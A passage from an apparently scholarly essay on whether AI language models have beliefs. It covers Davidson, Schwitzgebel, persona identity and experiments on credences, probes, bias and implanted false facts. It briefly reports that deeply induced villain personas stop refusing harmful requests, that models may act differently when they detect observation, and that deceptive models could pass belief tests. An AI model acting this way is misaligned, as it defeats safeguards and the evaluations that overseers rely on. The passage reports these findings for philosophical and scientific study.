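Some philosophers worry that telling Daniel he doesn't really believe in equal respect would only make him angry. He might be more willing to change if we agreed that he believes in it and then pointed out the reactions that don't fit. Schwitzgebel replies that the evidence on how best to confront people about prejudice is mixed. He would tell Daniel only that his attitude is complicated, which is easier to hear than a flat denial. He also sees a lot of himself in Daniel and thinks very few people are free of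 such conflicts.

Crane and Farkas point out that the right remedy for discrimination depends on its cause. We can try to change a prejudiced belief with evidence and argument, but evidence may do very little to change a preference, and the best we can hope for may be that the person stops acting on it. Even if we can't tell which it is, we can reduce the harm. Juliet could mark essays without seeing the names, which would protect her students whether her bias was a belief, a preference or something in between.

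## Do AI systems meet the conditions for having beliefs?

Several of the philosophers discussed so far also considered machines. In two essays from 1990, "Turing's Test" and "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson asked how much like a person an artefact would have to be to have thoughts. He saw no reason in principle why an artefact couldn't have them. If he found out that Daniel Dennett was made of silicon chips, he wrote, he would not change his mind about Dennett's mental powers. But he denied that anyone could discover whether a machine thinks just by talking to it.

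The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of that kind in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer and has to decide which is the woman. Davidson simplified the test so that the interrogator questions a single hidden object and has to decide whether it thinks. If its replies are in good English and show a wide knowledge of the world, they can't be luck, so they must come from somebody's thought. But it may be the thought of a programmer who knew what the words meant and gave the machine rules for combining them. Unlike Davidson's radical interpreter, who could see the rabbit run past when the stranger said "Gavagai", the interrogator sees only words, so she can't tell what the object means by "dog", or whether it means anything. Reading its program wouldn't help her, because a program specifies how to manipulate symbols, not what they stand for.

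Davidson therefore wanted an interpreter to watch the object respond to things that she could see too. Even then, a robot with a camera might say "That's a dog" at the right moments only because an engineer had programmed it to. Davidson thought such a robot need not know anything about dogs, because thoughts require a history of dealing with the things they are about. He imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy would seem to recognize his friends and speak English, but Davidson held that it would have no thoughts, since it had never encountered anything.

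Davidson also applied his holism to computers. A traveller in 1990 could learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 left Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. Davidson denied that the computer knew this, since it didn't know what a flight was or that Tuesday was a day of the week. He thought that someone could add that information, but that the machine would need much of the basic information people have before it could believe anything.

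### Do Davidson's conditions exclude language models?

A language model is an AI system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word, or part of a word. Developers make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training a language model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. These assistants can explain what a flight is, where Turin is and what would happen to a passenger who arrived at nine. If having a belief about Flight 19 takes a large body of connected information, they come much closer to having one than the computer Davidson had in mind.

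Many AI systems have more contact with the world than Turing's hidden computer. Shevlin (2026) notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that current assistants analyse users' photographs and videos, search the web and operate other software. A language model can also direct a robot. An interpreter can show such a system a dog, then a fox, then an empty kennel, and see how its words and movements change, so Davidson's complaint about typed conversation doesn't apply to it. Even for a text-only model, the complaint is about the evidence available to an interpreter. Concluding that the model has no thoughts would also require Davidson's further claim that what we could not interpret is not thought.

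The history requirement is harder to meet. Nobody wrote rules telling language models how to use the word "dog", so Davidson's story about the programmer doesn't fit them. But most of what they learned about dogs came secondhand, from text written by people who had met dogs. Davidson granted, in a similar case, that knowledge of dogs would have played some part in a computer's history, but he doubted that this was enough for the computer to know anything about them.

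Other theories of meaning require less of speakers. Saul Kripke argued that people can use a name to refer to someone they have never met and know almost nothing about, because they got the name from other speakers in a chain that leads back to that person. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that a model's words could refer to things in the same way, if the model counts as part of a community of speakers. Kripke thought that each speaker in the chain must intend to use the name as the previous one did, and it is unclear whether models have intentions. Some philosophers reply that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because it makes the model continue established usage. Others say that repeating a name is enough to pass it on.

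But the words in a printed encyclopedia refer to things too, and nobody thinks the encyclopedia has beliefs. An argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière is more relevant because it concerns what happens inside the model. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, they preserve the internal states that help it do so. Mollo and Millière argue that those states acquire the function of tracking facts about the world, much as natural selection gave hearts the function of pumping blood. On their view, a system can represent the world without a body or a camera.

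Davidson would probably still have required a system to have some direct contact with dogs before crediting it with beliefs about them. But his main support for this requirement is his verdict that the swamp copy has no thoughts, which many people would reject. If the copy asked for an umbrella when it rained and used it properly, we would naturally say it believed the umbrella would keep it dry. Davidson's essays give a good reason not to infer belief from a transcript alone, but a much weaker reason to deny that a system has beliefs when an interpreter can watch it at work.

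### Is it enough that we can predict them?

Other interpretationists require less history. In "What Does ChatGPT Want?", Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue that we should ascribe beliefs and desires to a chat assistant if this lets us predict its behaviour well without too much complexity. They suggest that such assistants want to be helpful, honest and harmless, and also want to achieve whatever goals their instructions give them (as reported in Beckmann and Butlin 2026, *Where is the Mind?*). Suppose a shop sets up an assistant to sell phones, and a customer asks how long her old phone will get security updates. Given these desires, we can predict that the assistant will give her the right date and then mention a newer phone. We could not realistically predict this from the model's billions of internal values, just as Dennett's chess player could not follow the electricity through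 the computer.

One objection to relying on prediction comes from Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a gigantic table. We could predict its replies by treating it as a rational speaker, but few people would say it has beliefs. Millière and Buckner point out that language models don't work this way, since they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorize only a limited amount. Still, the example suggests that whether a system has beliefs depends partly on how it produces its answers.

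Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore look inside the models as well. Their main example is a small model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce mostly legal moves. To find out how, the experimenters trained a separate program, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When researchers altered the internal activity as if a piece had changed colour, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. The model was therefore using the information about the board, which the probe alone could not have shown.

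The experiment also avoids Davidson's point about programs, because the researchers identified what the model's internal states represented by comparing them with the state of a real game. But Othello is a very small domain with fixed rules, and later work suggests that the model relies on many local rules of thumb, some of which conflict, instead of one consistent method.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but do not yet conclude that the models have beliefs. On nearly every theory, a believer must also be disposed to act on what it represents. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they make and carry out plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein find this evidence inconclusive because it is unclear whether the models' outputs are stable enough to count as the pursuit of goals. Experiments can measure how stable the outputs are.

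### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, thinks belief should not depend on what is deep inside a system. He calls a theory of belief superficial if it depends only on facts near the surface. His own dispositionalism is superficial because it bases belief on how a creature would act and what it would consciously feel, not on the state of its brain or circuits. Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, could therefore have beliefs whatever was in his head.

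Because machines may lack conscious feelings, Schwitzgebel introduces the term "belief*" for a state that has everything belief requires except the conscious part. For example, a nursing robot left a patient's pills in a drawer yesterday, and someone has since moved them. The robot believes* that the pills are still in the drawer, so it tells a visitor that they are there and goes to the drawer at pill time. When it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody has moved the pills rather than holding out an empty hand to the patient. A language model can have beliefs* without a body, but it has to give the same answer whenever someone asks, use that answer when it bears on another question, seldom contradict it, and keep to it until new evidence turns up.

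In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and reached the correct answer, cobalt. He concluded that the models of the time had no belief* on such matters, although they probably did on widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Much stronger models have since replaced those, so his examples are out of date, but the test still applies. It has to be applied to each claim separately, because a model may believe* one thing about chemistry and have no settled belief* about another.

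Schwitzgebel holds that a robot without any experience would be at best an in-between case of believing. Juliet is also an in-between case, but because her actions conflict with her words, whereas the robot's words and actions agree. He expects people to keep caring and arguing about whether robots are conscious, but to stop using the word "believe" to mark the difference. A separate word like "believe*" is awkward to say, and a nurse who wants to know where the robot will look for the pills will ask where it thinks they are. Eventually, he predicts, the word "belief" will change its meaning, and asking whether robots really believe will sound like a quibble.

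Smithies and colleagues argued only that a disposition to feel convinced is enough for belief. If they are right, a conscious machine could have beliefs even if its behaviour made no sense to anyone, and a machine without consciousness might still have beliefs for some other reason. A stricter theory might make the disposition necessary too. An unconscious machine would then have no beliefs, however consistent and well informed its behaviour, and we would have to find out whether a machine was conscious before we could say that it believed Paris was in France.

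Asking the robot whether it feels anything would not help much. People constantly write about being sure, doubtful or surprised, so a model trained on their writing will produce such remarks whether or not it has feelings. Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about machine consciousness for a long time. That doesn't refute the strict theory, which could be correct even if we can't tell whether the robot meets its conditions. But we would still need a word for what the nurse wants to know about the robot, and she already uses "belief" for it.

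### Starting from what people ordinarily say

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from everyday observations instead of a theory of belief. For example, when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it answers. They argue that answering a question requires understanding it, drawing on beliefs and trying to achieve something, and they conclude that ChatGPT has beliefs, desires and intentions. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* quotes their description of ChatGPT as "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

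They accuse many sceptics of a simple fallacy. These sceptics observe that a model predicts text and infer that it is just a text predictor, and so understands nothing. The same reasoning would show that a van Gogh is not a treasure because it is just pigment in oil. They also deny that a model's mistakes show that it has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and adults remember events that never happened. The card and bank-teller experiments support this point, since nobody concluded that the students who failed them had no beliefs. But the reply covers only limited errors. If a system's outputs were as incoherent as the last remarks of Ludwig's woman with the gun in the drawer, the errors would count against its having beliefs.

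The first step is the weakest. We also say that a cash machine "thinks" we have no money, and nobody means it literally. Cappelen and Dever devote a chapter to arguing that reports about ChatGPT are not metaphor, loose talk or pretence. Even so, a sceptic can accept that answering requires a network of beliefs and conclude that ChatGPT doesn't answer questions, because it has no beliefs. Davidson reasoned this way about the flight times, arguing that the computer didn't know what it told us because it lacked the network. Which conclusion we draw depends on whether we are surer that ChatGPT answers questions or that it has no beliefs. Ordinary speech can't settle which we should be surer of, because people learned to talk about answering long before anything but a person could do it.

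### Is the model playing a part?

Murray Shanahan and colleagues recommend thinking of chat assistants as playing roles. We can predict what Hamlet will do by considering what he believes and wants, without supposing that he exists. Similarly, we can talk about an assistant's beliefs without meaning it literally. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, also treats our dealings with chatbots as a kind of make-believe. Shanahan and colleagues present role-play mainly as a useful way to think about assistants, but others go further and say that there is only a performance.

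This view accounts well for some strange remarks. Anthropic once had a version of Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in its offices. Claudius announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, though it had no body. Nothing in its behaviour matched this claim, and a model trained on many messages from shopkeepers could easily have produced it without believing it.

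Shevlin objects that the comparison with actors leaves out the actor's own aims and knowledge. When an actor sounds angry on stage, we don't think he is angry, but we do think he wants to portray an angry man and knows how. If a language model has no beliefs or aims of its own, we need another explanation of why its characters are so easy to predict. The model may combine patterns from human writing, much as the Surrealists made pictures by each adding to a drawing without seeing the rest. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, which drifted from one voice to another. It is less convincing for an assistant that keeps up the same character while it searches for information, corrects its plan and works with other systems.

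Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which a model convincingly imitated Charles Darwin or another historical figure, while the internal states that mark claims as true or false stayed largely unchanged. An assistant playing Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refuses harmful requests. These results fit the idea that the model is like an actor with views of its own. But when researchers induce the Voldemort character more deeply, the assistant stops refusing, so the separation between actor and character can change.

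Representationalists may also object because, as Shevlin points out, models probably lack several features that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum consider essential to belief, such as the discomfort people feel when evidence conflicts with what they think. Shevlin replies that which features are essential depends on what we want to explain. The light-sensitive cells in a fly's eye work differently from ours, and a theory of human sight can say so, but a theory of animal sight has to cover both. Similarly, a science of minds in general might need a notion of belief that leaves out some features of the human kind. Shevlin suggests rating belief-like states on several scales, such as how well they respond to evidence and how widely they figure in reasoning. A chess computer would rate low on the second scale because it can use its "beliefs" only for chess, while a language model would rate much higher.

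### What would the believer be?

Suppose one user tells an assistant that the office party is on Thursday, while a colleague in another conversation tells it that the party is on Friday. It helps each of them plan accordingly. If the believer is the trained model behind both conversations, it seems to have incompatible beliefs. If each conversation has its own believer, the two believers disagree, but neither is inconsistent.

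Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to something tied to a single conversation. He credits it with at least "quasi-beliefs", a cautious term that, like Schwitzgebel's asterisk, leaves open whether these are real beliefs. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he rejects the view that we are talking to the trained model, partly because the model is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation, and partly because it behaves so differently in different settings. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one reply may come from a computer in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each computer may be handling many other conversations at the same time.

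Sometimes a company switches to a different model halfway through a conversation. Chalmers thinks that the user is still talking to the same thing, which he calls a thread. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because of how models carry information forward. As a model processes each word, it stores information that it can retrieve when it processes later words. In a model called Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers with 8 channels each for retrieving information, the prediction after the first hundred words or word parts draws on

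8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate links to what came before. Some of this information resembles a plan. When researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme, internal activity standing for "rabbit" appeared before it had begun the second line, which duly ended in "rabbit".

If another model took over after the words "His hunger", it would receive the words but not the plan, and might finish with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin infer that a new mind would have taken over. When the same model moves to another computer, it usually rebuilds the stored information from the transcript almost exactly, so they see no need to posit a new mind. Jonathan Birch thinks that even a conversation with one model has no lasting participant, because only the transcript and the unchanging model connect one step to the next. The rabbit example is good evidence against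 him, since the model was using a plan that was not yet in the transcript.

A conversation may also contain more than one character. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable set of dispositions that we can interpret as a character with its own beliefs and values. In one experiment, researchers gradually led the model Qwen 3 32B away from its usual assistant persona until it claimed to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin then edited the information the model had stored from its own earlier replies, without changing the transcript. When asked "Who are you?", the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times before the edit and a language model all ten times afterwards.

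They consider two ways of counting believers by persona. On the first, a new believer appears whenever the persona changes within a conversation. On the second, the mechanisms behind the assistant persona are a single believer that takes part in many conversations. The assistant would then have contradictory information about the office party, but it would have the same values throughout.

Someone could treat a change in an AI system's persona as only a change of personality. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and rude after an iron rod passed through his head, and we still think of him as the same man. But Gage had the same body before and after the accident, while a conversation has no body we could use to decide whether we are still dealing with the same individual.

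How we count believers affects how rational a system looks. If we count a new believer at every change of opinion, no believer will ever contradict itself, just as we could make an incoherent person seem rational by assigning each remark to a separate fragment of their mind. Goldstein and Lederman guard against this by asking for an interpretation that doesn't divide the system too finely. Beckmann and Butlin want a persona to recur in different conversations and to resist change once it is active. The usual assistant persona seems to meet this standard. For most other personas the evidence is thin, and much of it comes from a study of 275 roles in three fairly small models. If characters turn out to change gradually into one another, there may be no fact about how many believers a long conversation contains.

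## What does an AI system believe when its answers, choices and internal states disagree?

Suppose an assistant puts the chance that a patient has kidney disease at 60%, then declines a bet that would win it two points if the patient has the disease and lose it one point if not. We could say that it believes what it told us and bets badly, that the refusal shows what it really believes, or that there is no fact about what it believes. We had much the same options with Juliet. But she would soon remember her earlier answers if we kept testing her, whereas a language model can answer thousands of questions with no memory of the previous ones. Researchers can also read and alter its internal activity.

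### Sixteen answers and one hidden number

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three areas. In one area, the models read patients' profiles from a US health survey and judged whether each patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which player is secretly a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

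Smolin and Wilder collected 16 answers about each case. Three were direct estimates: a probability, a choice among five probability ranges, and a rating of how likely the event was. The other 13 were decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One decision let the model choose how high the probability had to be before acting, and the other 12 set that threshold in three equivalent ways. Four prompts stated it directly (5%, 10%, 20% or 33.3%), four stated how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, and four offered a bet. For example, if a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, acting makes sense from a probability of 33.3%, and so does taking a bet that gains two points or loses one.

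The experimenters then supposed that a single hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 answers about a case. Stated probabilities could scatter around this number. Each decision prompt had its own switching point, the degree of belief at which the model was as likely to act as not. If we write probabilities as odds, so that 60% becomes 60/40 or 1.5, the formula is

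odds that the model acts = (odds of the event ÷ odds at the switching point)*ᵇ*,

where the odds of the event come from the hidden number and *b* measures how sharply choices change around the switching point. The formula requires the model to become likelier to act as its degree of belief rises. Without some such restriction, one number could encode any behaviour at all, just as an unlimited supply of fragments could make any behaviour look rational.

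To test the idea, Smolin and Wilder estimated the hidden number from the three direct answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the answers from the decisions in the same way. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weak models. The strong models' decisions remained predictable even when the experimenters had fitted the formula to other areas and other wordings of the question. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

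They also tried giving each case two hidden numbers. If a model had one opinion that governed its reports and another that influenced its choices, the second number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference.

This doesn't yet show that a single state lies behind the answers. Two doctors who have never met will agree about many patients because both consider age and blood pressure, so we could predict one doctor's decisions from the other's estimates. We need to know whether a model's answers still vary together when the patient stays the same.

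### One patient, several lines of reasoning

Smolin and Wilder tested this with two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. The model wrote five separate passages of reasoning for each of 30 cases in each area. The experimenters then asked for a probability five times after each passage, which gave 25 answers per case. Typically, about half of the variation among these answers depended on which passage came before them.

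In a further experiment, each model wrote 20 passages about each case and answered all 16 questions after every passage. Its reports and decisions generally predicted each other better when they followed the same passage than when they followed different ones. The comparison with the two doctors can't explain this, because the facts about the patient were the same throughout. Answers that follow the same passage share a written argument, but people also work things out on paper and then act on the result. These beliefs seem to belong more to a conversation than to the trained model, although answers given after a different passage still had some predictive value.

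Before the model has reasoned about a case, there may be no fact about its degree of belief. Suppose that five passages of reasoning it might write would lead it to estimates of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. The model need not start out with a credence of 50%, the average of these, since nothing in it may correspond to that figure. Like Sally thinking about cows, it forms its estimate in the course of answering. If all five passages would lead to estimates between 55% and 65%, we have much better grounds for saying that it already thought the event somewhat likely.

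### Saying 60% and refusing the bet

At 60%, the bet is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points on average. A model that believed its estimate and cared only about average points would accept, as it should at any probability above a third. The refusal may mean that the model's real degree of belief is below a third, or that it has a high switching point. The table uses the formula, with *b* set at 3, to compare a model that switches at a third with one that switches at 70%.

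| Degree of belief | Chance of accepting if it switches at 33.3% | Chance of accepting if it switches at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 70% | 2% |
| 60% | 96% | 21% |
| 80% | Over 99% | 83% |

The second model refuses the bet about four times out of five when its degree of belief is 60%. Its bets still follow its beliefs, because it accepts far more often when it thinks the patient is likelier to be ill. A switching point of 70% would be reasonable if losing one point mattered 2⅓ times as much to it as gaining two. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found a similar pattern when models chose whether to accept contracts for tasks. Their choices were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, but all the models were risk-averse.

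A model may also fail to adopt the payoffs in its instructions. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions research in which models tended to revert to their own preferences instead of following the user's. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

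So we can learn very little from one refusal, but more bets would usually settle the matter. If the model accepts more often as its stated probability rises, we can say that it believes what it says and is cautious about betting. If its choices are unrelated to its estimates, we have no reason to treat those estimates as the beliefs behind its choices. Ramsey had to find a bet that revealed a person's credences however strong their desires were, but here we can use hundreds of choices to estimate the probability at which the model switches from refusing to accepting.

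### Why other experiments find mismatches

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, reached a much less favourable conclusion. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about open questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave them the market's probabilities and told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet on the side favoured by its own estimate more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. These models are older than the strongest ones Smolin and Wilder tested, which explains some of the difference, since weaker models did badly in both studies.

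But something fairly stable guided the bets, because a model's bets under one payoff rule agreed closely with its bets under another. It might have been a poor betting strategy. If a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market price implies 80%, the model should bet against the event, because the event is overpriced. A model that always backed the more likely outcome would bet on the event, while still believing that its probability was 60%. Pal and colleagues checked that most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. We could test the explanation by changing the market price and seeing whether the model ever switched sides.

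In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's stated probability includes all the information it uses to make a decision. Suppose a model gives each of 400 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only 100 of them with it. If the 30% estimate included all the information the model used, about 30% of the patients in each group, diagnosed and undiagnosed, should have the disease. If 45% of the diagnosed patients and 25% of the others have it, the model's choices contain information that its estimates leave out.

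All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test, though the stronger models' failures were mostly small. Knowing the decision as well as the estimate reduced errors in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% or 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. A model that reported and chose at random would pass, so Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as stated probabilities rose. The choices clearly did so in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly did not in only one.

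Yamin and colleagues collected the estimate and the decision in separate conversations. The experiment with the passages of reasoning showed that a model may reach a different estimate when it reasons again from the start. A decision could therefore contain information beyond the collected estimate even if the model always acted on the estimate it had reached in that conversation. When Smolin and Wilder combined all 16 answers to estimate the hidden number, the decisions of highly capable models added very little information about the truth, though they measured this differently from Yamin and colleagues.

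Other experiments test whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. For example, if half of a group of patients smoke, and a model gives the smokers a 40% chance of heart disease and the others 30%, it should give the whole group 35%. Yamin and colleagues found that models often broke this rule, including models whose choices fitted their estimates well. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), probabilities from separate conversations often conflicted, but stronger models were mostly consistent within a single conversation. That could be because a model forms separate beliefs in each conversation, or because it uses its earlier answers to make later ones match.

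A model can also respond to new evidence inconsistently and still do well. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared Bayes's rule with the ways models revise their probabilities. Some ways came close to the rule, while others relied on a learned rule of thumb, which often gave better results. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' assumptions about the world are partly wrong. Similarly, a doctor might say that a blood test is 99% reliable when it is really 80% reliable. If she applied Bayes's rule to her own figure, she would trust the test too much. She would serve her patients better if she habitually discounted test results, but then it would be unclear how reliable she believed the test to be, because she would say 99% and reason as if the figure were lower.

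Like the students' mistake about Linda, these inconsistencies don't rule out having beliefs. They matter more when we want to say exactly how confident a model is.

### Looking for beliefs inside a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) doubted that behaviour alone would reveal what a model believes. We can offer a model a bet but can't pay it, and it might not care about money if we could. They therefore proposed looking inside models for a state that marks claims as true or false, and set out four criteria for treating such a state as belief-like. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that they were too pessimistic about behaviour, at least for simple choices by strong models, but their criteria still describe what internal evidence would have to show.

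The first criterion is accuracy. Beliefs read from a model's internal state should mostly be true on questions the model ought to be able to answer, a requirement Herrmann and Levinstein compare to Davidson's principle of charity. They had previously tested a probe that reads internal states on common facts. It was right more than 80% of the time, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probe was apparently detecting something that usually accompanied truth in its training examples, perhaps that a statement was easy to verify online or that most people in the West believed it.

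The second criterion, coherence, requires the readings to fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work on different subjects, from cities to numbers. Under the last criterion, use, the model's advice for a rainy day should get worse if researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. All four criteria come in degrees, and uniformity is partly about our convenience. A model could keep track of truth differently for every subject, and its beliefs would just be harder for us to read.

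Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against the four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering the models' internal states reliably changed their behavior, but coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied material found a direction in the models' internal activity that marked truth consistently across subjects. Mendozza and Søgaard take this as evidence that the models can have propositional attitudes, at least on accounts such as minimal functionalism.

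Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that a state could meet the criteria without being a belief. It might be an acceptance, like a lawyer's policy of treating her client as innocent. Acceptances also guide what people say and have to be fairly consistent, but they change with practical purposes, whereas beliefs change with evidence. To tell which a model has, we have to vary its task and its evidence and watch what it does. A probe alone is also not enough when beliefs are fragmented, because a reading taken in one situation may not hold in another.

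Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish sense their surroundings with electrical fields, and researchers studied their responses by applying signals to the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, researchers realized that whole-body signals came mainly from other fish, while prey produced much narrower ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

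This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, but behaviour has limits too. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated enough deceiver could pass their tests. Suppose a model denies a claim while a probe indicates it takes the claim to be true. Researchers could alter the internal state the probe detected and see what else changed. If the model's plans and other answers depended on that state and only the direct denial didn't, we should suspect that the denial was insincere, as we would with Karen's exam answer. If nothing the model did depended on the state, the probe would have found information that the model carries without believing it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) does part of this work. It measures stated and internal beliefs separately as models play games, and reports gaps between what models observe, believe and do.

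### Models that reject stereotypes and follow them

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a conflict much like Juliet's in eight language models. Their developers had trained them to follow human values, and the models appear unbiased on standard tests. In one task, adapted from the Implicit Association Test, the model writes one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, next to each word in a list. In the other, it makes a decision about two people, such as which should lead a workshop on management and which a workshop on the home. The models showed widespread bias across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

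The word task is weak evidence of belief. Someone who has to divide words between Ben and Julia with nothing else to go on may just follow a familiar pattern, as most of us would in pairing salt with pepper. The decisions are better evidence, but there too the model has to treat two people differently when it knows almost nothing about them. Juliet, by contrast, marked her students' essays unfairly even though she had the essays in front of her.

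We could also have a model mark the essays. If changing only the name at the top changed the mark, the model's bias would affect how it assessed evidence. To look for something like Juliet's surprise, we could measure the probability the model assigns to Julia winning the physics prize. A low probability might only show that the model expects people to write stories in which Ben wins, so we would also have to ask for a forecast about real students. If the bias appeared only when the model had to divide words between two names, we would have little reason to say that it believed the stereotype. If the bias also affected marks and forecasts, the model would be in Juliet's position. More experiments might not tell us whether it believed in equality, because the answer would depend on how much weight we gave each kind of evidence, as it did when we scored Juliet.

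### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can also try to create a belief of their choosing in a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in models and tested how deeply the models believed them. They checked whether a model used the claim in related reasoning, whether it kept to the claim when challenged, and whether probes found that it represented the claim in the same way as things it really knew.

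For example, suppose researchers teach a model that cakes should bake at a much higher temperature than they should. A model that has only learned to repeat the claim will give the wrong temperature when asked, while one that believes the claim will also overestimate a bakery's electricity bill and defend the temperature to a sceptical pastry chef.

Neither instructing a model to treat a claim as true nor directly editing its internal numerical values implanted the claim deeply, but training it on many invented documents that took the claim for granted often did. Claims implanted this way frequently behaved like the model's real knowledge on all three tests. When a model's answers, reasoning and internal states agree like this, it is hard to see why anyone would doubt that it holds this particular belief, unless they doubt that models have any beliefs.

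The method was less reliable for claims that contradicted basic facts. Models gave these up more easily, and probes could tell them apart from real knowledge. Davidson's holism would lead us to expect this. A claim about oven temperatures can fit with a model's other beliefs about baking, but a claim that conflicts with most of physics has little to support it. If a model asserts such a claim and drops it at the first challenge, we can say the model never fully believed it. In less extreme cases, a claim might survive some challenges and affect some estimates, and we could fairly describe the model's attitude to it as "in-between".

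Training a model on a narrow task can also make its answers less consistent. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) put the same questions to models repeatedly. Leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models trained on narrow tasks often took incompatible positions, including about themselves. A single answer from such a model is therefore poor evidence of what it believes.

### When is a line of text a deed?

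We weighed Juliet's marks against her words partly because marks have consequences that words usually lack. In most of these experiments, the model's avowal and its choice are both text, and the choice has no such consequences. For example, no patient is screened when a model recommends screening. The Werewolf prompt asks how the model would vote if this were the final vote, which is close to asking for another opinion. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) describes earlier research in which models answered differently when asked for their opinion than when asked which action they would take. That inconsistency is real, but it is more like Jack's trouble with the name of the person in 23-H than like hypocrisy.

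A model's text can also be an action. In a chat, "Delete the old backups" is only advice, but a model connected to a company's computers can issue the command and delete them. Friedman and Duede count both what a model says in conversation and how it uses tools as behaviour. They also warn that a system might act differently when it detects that it is being observed, so even a real action in a test may not show what it would do elsewhere.

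It is just as hard to decide whether a model's answer is an avowal, since an avowal has to be sincere. Training on people's ratings gives a model a reason of sorts to reject stereotypes, whatever else is going on inside it. Juliet had a similar reason, because her colleagues would have been shocked if she had said anything else. Friedman and Duede point out that a model's account of how it reached an answer is also often misleading. The shoppers who preferred the right-hand stockings explained their choices just as poorly.

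For a language model, it is more useful to compare direct questions about a claim with tasks where the claim matters but nobody mentions it, such as marking essays under different names or estimating a bakery's electricity bill. These tasks also produce only text, but a model that has merely learned the approved answer to a direct question is less likely to pass them.

### A secret that may not exist

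*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a version of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to secretly pick something from a list and answer yes or no as the user tries to guess it. A person who agrees to play has something in mind before the first question, but a model might not. Suppose it has told us it is thinking of a farm animal bigger than a dog. We ask it to name the animal and it says "horse", but when we return to the same point in the conversation and ask again, it says "cow".

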